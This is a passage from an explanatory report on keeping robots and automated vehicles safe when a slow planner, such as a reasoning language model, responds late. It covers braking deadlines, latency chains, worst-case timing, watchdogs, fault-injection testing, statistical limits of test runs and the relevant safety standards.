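| Computer | Tokens per second | Time for 256 tokens (s) | Time for 640 tokens (s) | Immediate answers | Full reasoning |
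|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 39 | 6.6 | 16 | Too many wrong decisions | Passed |
| Orin, idle | 10 | 26 | 64 | Too many wrong decisions | Passed |
| Orin, processing images | 5.9 | 43 | 108 | Too many wrong decisions | Too many late arrivals |

The model's immediate answers led to wrong decisions in 25% of sign missions and 37% of delivery missions. Full reasoning cut these shares to 1% and 2%, but it took too long on the busy Orin, which is closest to a working robot. For signs, the only budget that passed there was 256 tokens. For deliveries, all three rules that set a budget for each message passed, because they set it to 640 tokens for nearly every message. They therefore offered little over a fixed budget, and the gain came from finding the right number of tokens for the task.

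The robot never collided while it was moving, and no policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions. With the desktop and a budget of 256 tokens, the deadlines also made late arrivals in the sign missions 64% less common than they were for a robot that stopped whenever the model reasoned.

Iqbal then ran 600 missions live, with the Orin running the model and controlling the simulated robot at the same time. Each row covers 150 missions, and the second number in each pair comes from an offline replay of the same missions:

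| Orin, task and budget | Reasoning time (s) | Wrong decisions, live / replay | Contacts with the stopped robot, live / replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, signs, 256 tokens | 26.4 | 9 / 7 | 59 / 49 |
| Idle, deliveries, 640 tokens | 54.4 | 4 / 4 | 37 / 19 |
| Busy, signs, 256 tokens | 45.0 | 9 / 7 | 53 / 49 |
| Busy, deliveries, 640 tokens | 92.5 | 4 / 4 | 42 / 42 |

The live run or its replay recorded a close call, a wrong decision or a late arrival in 32 missions, and the two agreed on all three outcomes in 24 of those. The live robot made wrong decisions in 6% of its 300 sign missions, above the 5% target that the same budget had met offline. With that number of missions, the excess could be due to chance, but the live result does not confirm the offline one.

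Replay predicted stops less accurately. On the real Orin, the timed check rejected two to seven times as many new plans as in replay, so the robot stopped more often. An offline test that assumes checks are quick will therefore underestimate how often the robot stops and blocks the way.

The recorded answers may not be typical either. Iqbal used greedy decoding, although Qwen, the model's developer, warns against it in thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions". This may have made full reasoning look slower than it would be with the recommended settings. Greedy decoding also produces nearly the same answer each time, so the missions cover differences between messages but not how much answers to the same message can vary.

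### Ten seconds of driving and a minute of standing

The latest braking time the robot considers is 10 seconds ahead, so the deadline can't be longer than that, even in an empty corridor. In the live missions, the model reasoned for about 26 to 93 seconds. If the robot computes its deadline only once, when the model starts to reason, it stands still for at least 16 seconds in the fastest of the four conditions and 82 in the slowest. The 64% reduction in late arrivals was measured on the desktop, where the model finished within about 7 seconds, so the robot could often keep driving until the answer arrived.

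Allowing later candidates would help only in quiet corridors, because the pedestrian discs keep growing. The robot could instead compute a new deadline from each new observation without the language model, as *gatekeeper* does with its committed trajectories. But the conformal guarantee covers only one stretch at a time. If the margins had a 10% chance of failing in each stretch, adding the failure rates over ten renewals would give a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. The designer would need a much smaller failure rate per stretch, which would require larger discs.

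The robot's safety record also depends on what counts as a collision. Pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the 63,000 missions in the main round and in 32% of the live missions. Iqbal counts these contacts separately from close calls, much as a stationary robot is not to blame for a collision under Vaskov and colleagues' not-at-fault rule. The deadline guarantees that the robot can stop without hitting anyone, but the robot may still stop in a bad place.

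Real people would usually walk around a stationary robot, so 23% is probably too high for an ordinary office. It may be more realistic for people who are looking at their phones, pushing a trolley or unable to see the robot. The simulated robot also had the pedestrians' exact positions and movements, and nobody tested the method with real sensors or on a physical robot. Longer reasoning did not lead to more contacts in the live missions, since there were more contacts for signs than for deliveries. Reducing the token budget may therefore help less than choosing a better place to stop. For example, the software could stop the robot beside a wall when possible, so that people have room to pass.

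*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback along with its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by stopping constantly is of little use. If a stop leaves the paper's own robot stuck, it can reverse to the last place where it had a permitted action, plan again with more candidates, or ask a human. But the human is also a slow planner with no time bound, a problem that affected Waymo's customers during the San Francisco blackout.

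### Letting old advice fade

A deadline gives a plan full authority until one moment and none afterwards. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, reduce the influence of old advice gradually. On their pavement robot, a fast learned planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second, and a vision-language model picks the one that best suits the scene. By the time the answer arrives, the robot has moved and the planner has replaced those paths. The software therefore gives a bonus to whichever new paths most resemble the chosen one, and multiplies it by

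e^(−t/τ),

where t is the age of the advice and τ is between 3 and 5 seconds. Median response times ranged from 1.7 seconds for the fastest model they tested to 22 for the slowest. With τ = 5 seconds, the fastest model's advice would arrive with 71% of its full weight and the slowest model's with 1%.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in more than 80% of trials with delays of up to 5 seconds. When it followed the chosen path directly, its success rate fell sharply once the delay exceeded 2 seconds. The robot never has to stop and wait for the model, because the fast planner always has a path of its own. But the safety of that path depends on a neural network that has learned to avoid obstacles, with no proof that it always will. The robot therefore still needs a separate safety filter.

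Fading suits preferences, such as which side of a pavement to use. It is unsafe for a sign saying that a corridor is closed, because the closure would expire after about ten seconds and the robot might drive in. A prohibition has to stay in force until new information lifts it, even if the model that read the sign never produces another output.

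## Testing the timing claim

Safety filters, verified stops and braking deadlines all remove the planner's response time from the safety argument, but they require the fast layer to measure, check and brake on time. An assessor should therefore ask for the fast layer's longest reaction time and the evidence for it.

### The latency chain

The car in the following-distance example drives at 15 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, so it must be braking within 0.68 seconds of the moment the car in front does. A latency chain lists every stage between those two events, including the time that information spends waiting. These are illustrative figures for a car whose camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds and whose safety filter runs every 20:

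| Stage | Typical (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next picture | 25 | 50 |
| Exposure and transfer | 20 | 25 |
| Object detector (a neural network) | 25 | 45 |
| Wait for the next filter cycle | 10 | 20 |
| Safety filter | 1 | 5 |
| Message to the brakes | 2 | 10 |
| Brakes reach the required force | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 233 | 405 |

The longest times add up to 405 milliseconds, which leaves 275 milliseconds of slack. The car needs a gap of 23 metres and has 30. The brakes account for more than half of the total time, and a detector twice as fast would save only 22 milliseconds.

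Designers can easily underestimate the chain's total delay. If the detector's log starts when a picture reaches the computer's memory, it leaves out the first two stages. Software that accepts a new object only after detecting it in three pictures adds another 100 milliseconds. Adding up the stages works only if each one finishes before its next input arrives. If the detector took 90 milliseconds on each of two pictures in a row, the second would wait 40 milliseconds before the detector started on it, and the chain would grow by 85 milliseconds instead of 45.

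ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the Simplex-based standard for unmanned aircraft, requires a similar chain from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. Its list of possible stages includes the time to initialise the fallback, which a designer may forget if the fallback program is normally idle. The standard also requires the software that prepares sensor data to report the latency of its output, so the monitor can detect old data.

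### Calculating and measuring the longest time

The 45-millisecond figure for the detector needs justification. Worst-case execution time analysis calculates an upper limit on the running time from the program's code and a model of the processor. The alternative is to run the program many times and record the longest time.

Analysis works well for short programs on simple processors. The monitor for the drone flying at a wall needs only a few multiplications and a comparison, and an engineer can count the clock cycles. On a modern processor, the time for one instruction depends on what ran before it. Such processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If reading a value takes 1 nanosecond from the cache and 100 from main memory, a million reads made one after another take between 1 and 100 milliseconds. An analysis that cannot establish which values are in the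 cache has to assume 100 milliseconds. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues note in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that a tight limit is hard to find on such hardware, while a cautious one is often far too pessimistic because the worst case almost never occurs.

An object detector does nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so its number of operations is easier to bound than the number of tokens a reasoning model will generate. But its weights are usually too large for the cache, so it has to read them from main memory, which other programs are using at the same time. If the detector shares a graphics processor with the planner, a small urgent job may also have to wait for a large one, under scheduling rules that manufacturers often do not publish. A detector on a shared chip can slow down, as Iqbal's language model did when its computer was also processing camera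 images.

Measurement includes all these effects, but only under the conditions of the test. In their abstract, Jäger and colleagues give 4.13 milliseconds as the "worst-case" time of their decision module, but this is the longest time they measured, not a proven limit. At 20 decisions a second, their measurements represent 68 minutes of driving. Even under the same conditions, another 68 minutes would have a 50% chance of including a slower decision, and the data put no limit on how slow it could be. According to Xu and colleagues, industry often adds a safety margin, such as 50% spare processor capacity, without formally analyzing at what point the system becomes unsafe.

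A designer can avoid having to prove a time limit for the neural network by adding a timer that starts the brakes if the detector misses its deadline. The network's speed then affects only how often the car brakes unnecessarily, and the designer has to prove time limits only for the timer, the filter's check and the brake command. These are small programs that can run on a simple processor. Each missing picture adds 50 milliseconds, so with 275 milliseconds of slack the timer could allow five missing pictures in a row before braking.

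### Isolation

A time limit for a program that runs alone cannot be relied on if another program can delay it. The crashes in the SOTER drone simulations, where the backup ran too late, are an example. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls the required property "freedom from interference". *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) points out that splitting software into modules does not establish this property. The designer also has to analyse how the modules compete for time, memory, communication and other resources, and which common causes, such as a shared sensor, could make them fail together.

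A separate processor with its own memory and power supply protects the filter and fallback best. A partition on a shared processor reserves a fixed share of time and memory for them, but other programs may still compete for the caches and the connection to main memory. Priorities protect them less, because a high-priority filter runs first whenever it is ready but must still wait for any data it needs that the planner has locked.

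A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fixed action unless a program keeps resetting it. In the car, the brake computer could act as one by applying the brakes if it has received no permission to drive for 100 milliseconds. Suppose the filter freezes at the worst moment, just before checking the picture that shows the front car braking. By then, up to 140 milliseconds have passed since the front car braked. The last permission may take 10 milliseconds to arrive, the watchdog waits another 100, and the brakes need 250. The total is 500 milliseconds, which is within the 680 available.

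Under this arrangement, braking starts when permissions stop arriving, so the fallback does not depend on a command getting through. ASTM requires the fallback's output to be available when the monitor selects it, which rules out a fallback that must first get a route from the planner. The filter should send each permission only after completing a check, and include the time of the snapshot it checked. If a separate part of the program sent permissions automatically, it would keep sending them after the check had frozen.

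The planner can also disable the monitor with bad data, such as a plan long enough to fill the monitor's memory. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of how a working group revised the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues advise designers to protect the monitor from being corrupted by any data that has not passed the standard's checks. They also say the monitor and fallback must meet the assurance level that the planner's function would otherwise have needed.

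### Guarantees that allow missed deadlines

Braking after every late computation would be safe but impractical. Weakly-hard constraints let a designer permit some missed deadlines and prove their consequences. Xu and colleagues define one version in which the program must meet at least m deadlines in any k consecutive periods, so it may miss at most k − m. Another version limits only the number of consecutive misses.

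The designer also has to choose what happens after a missed deadline. The machine can hold its last command or set the command to zero. A zero command stops a wheeled robot but makes a drone fall if the command is thrust. The designer can also let the late computation finish and skip the next one, or end it at its deadline. If late computations are ended, a language model that always needs 40 seconds never delivers a plan under a 30-second deadline.

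Suppose a balancing robot's lean shrinks by 20% in every period in which its controller is on time and grows by 50% in every period in which it is late. With three misses in ten periods, the lean is multiplied by

0.8⁷ × 1.5³ = 0.71,

so it dies away over time. With four misses the factor is 1.33, and the robot eventually falls over. The controller therefore has to meet at least seven deadlines in any ten periods.

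Even then, the robot may fall before the lean has died away. Three misses in a row multiply the lean by 3.4, so a robot that falls at 20 degrees must be leaning by less than 6 degrees when the misses begin. For this reason, Xu and colleagues argue that stability is not enough for safety. One of their measures is how far the machine can deviate from its ideal path within a limited time, under any permitted pattern of misses.

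A low average miss rate does not guarantee a limit on misses in every ten periods. If a controller missed 1% of its deadlines at random, about one window of ten periods in 500,000 would contain four or more misses. At 20 periods a second, 500,000 windows pass in about seven hours. Real misses also tend to cluster, because whatever made one computation late often delays the next. A small monitor can enforce the limit by counting misses and switching to the fallback after the third in any ten periods. The fallback must run on a processor that is meeting its deadlines.

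### Making the planner fail on purpose

An assessor can test all this by fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately and observing the response. The plan below is for the robot that drives at 2 m/s, replaces its plan every half second and ends each plan with a one-second stop:

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected behaviour | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late planner | Deliver plans shortly before and shortly after the switching time | The robot begins its verified stop and discards the late plan | It jerks onto the late plan or drives on along the old one |
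| Silent planner | End the planner program, or freeze it with its connection open | The robot stands still within 1.5 seconds and 2 metres of its last switch to a new plan | It keeps moving, or the monitor reports a frozen planner as healthy |
| Outdated answer | Place a box on the new route after the planner has taken its picture | The filter measures again and rejects the plan | The robot sets off towards the box |
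| Flooded processor | Make the planner use all the computing time and memory it can get and send thousands of messages a second | The fast layer meets its deadlines and discards surplus messages | It misses deadlines, or the messages it reads get older and older |

The simulator's clock must keep running while the planner computes. Several of the experiments described earlier paused it, which hides these faults. On a physical robot, the assessor should time the response from outside, with a high-speed camera or a sensor on the brakes, because the robot's own log may not cover every step of the response. The log can still confirm that the fault occurred, which matters because a run in which the planner happened to answer on time doesn't test the timing claim.

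Xu and colleagues note that a missed deadline may matter far more during a sharp manoeuvre than in steady driving. The assessor should therefore inject faults at top speed, in tight turns and close to obstacles, and vary when in the control cycle each fault occurs. It also helps to test faults in combination, for example by having the planner overload the processor and then stop sending commands. The assessor should also record the distance left in each run, because a robot that always stops 1 centimetre from the wall passes every test with almost no margin.

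The assessor should repeat the flooding test with every new planner, because a larger planner on a shared processor may use time or memory that the old one left free. Hobbs and colleagues list as an advantage of runtime assurance that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification. This is true of the filter's logic but may not be true of its timing.

### What a run of successes can prove

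If a machine fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2% and n = 1,500, that chance is 5%. Each of Iqbal's test conditions has 1,500 missions. If none fails, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that condition is below about 0.2%. For large n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n with no failures and 4.7/n with one, so after a single failure the assessor would need about 2,400 runs to reach 0.2%.

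That limit is far above the failure rates people expect of vehicles. If each run lasted one minute, 1,500 runs would add up to 25 hours and could not rule out a failure every eight or nine hours. The inventors of RSS put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system matches that rate would take three million hours without a fatal accident. Hobbs and colleagues cite an aviation target of one failure per billion hours, which would take three billion hours without a failure to show. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night would need 114 years to log those hours, and nobody could change the software during that time.

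The runs must also be independent. Running a simulator 1,500 times from the same starting point with the same random numbers gives the same result every time. Timing logs can have a similar problem. A filter that runs 50 times a second completes 1.5 million cycles in a little over eight hours, but a slow spell may affect hundreds of neighbouring cycles. Even if every cycle were independent, eight hours without a missed deadline could not rule out an average of one miss every three hours.

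Fault injection gives more information per run because it skips the long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose the planner is silenced in 1,500 independent tests and the robot stops correctly every time. If the planner falls silent once in 1,000 hours of normal operation, then the robot fails to stop after a silence at most about twice in a million hours, with 95% confidence. This calculation holds only if the injected silences resemble real ones and the designer knows how often real ones occur. It also leaves out faults that nobody thought to inject. Tests can therefore expose a wrong latency chain or a missing watchdog, but a claim of a very low failure rate has to rest on the proof, with tests checking the proof's assumptions.

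### What the standards require

The ASTM standard requires designers to quantify latency but sets no maximum in milliseconds. A single limit would make little sense for aircraft ranging from small drones to passenger planes. The standard's scope excludes the integration of hardware and software, which was the source of SOTER's late backups. It recommends partitioning, but an assessor would need other documents to judge whether a shared processor is safe. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

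ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together fit into this interval. Suppose the hazardous event is the moment after which the car can no longer brake in time. For the frozen filter, the interval is then 540 milliseconds, the 680 available minus the 140 already passed. Detection takes up to 110 milliseconds and the brakes 250, so the design meets the requirement.

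The standard covers hazards caused by faults. A planner that takes a minute because the question is hard may be working as intended, and such cases fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. The designer has to consider both, since either can leave the car without a plan when it needs one.

The vocabulary of the current edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision. Its successor, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), was a working draft in March 2026. In *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), HORIBA MIRA expected the complete third edition in the last quarter of 2027. It also observed "tick box" attitudes among users of the standard, which specifies what they must do but not necessarily how to do it.

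The United Nations' vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts is a global technical regulation. Countries that signed a 1998 agreement still have to bring it into their national rules, in whole or in part, or explain why they cannot (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

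The rules for automated driving rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The latency chain and the fault-injection results would belong in it.

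Some of the systems that the rules cover rely on a person to take over, and that person is in effect a planner that may never respond. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is not enough without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also warned American regulators that a safety case without independent assessment could become a documentation exercise. That warning applies to timing too, since a manufacturer could present an average latency as a limit, and only an assessor with access to the system could detect this. Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle had begun a minimal risk manoeuvre or used remote assistance,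 which would help investigators identify crashes that involved a slow response. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
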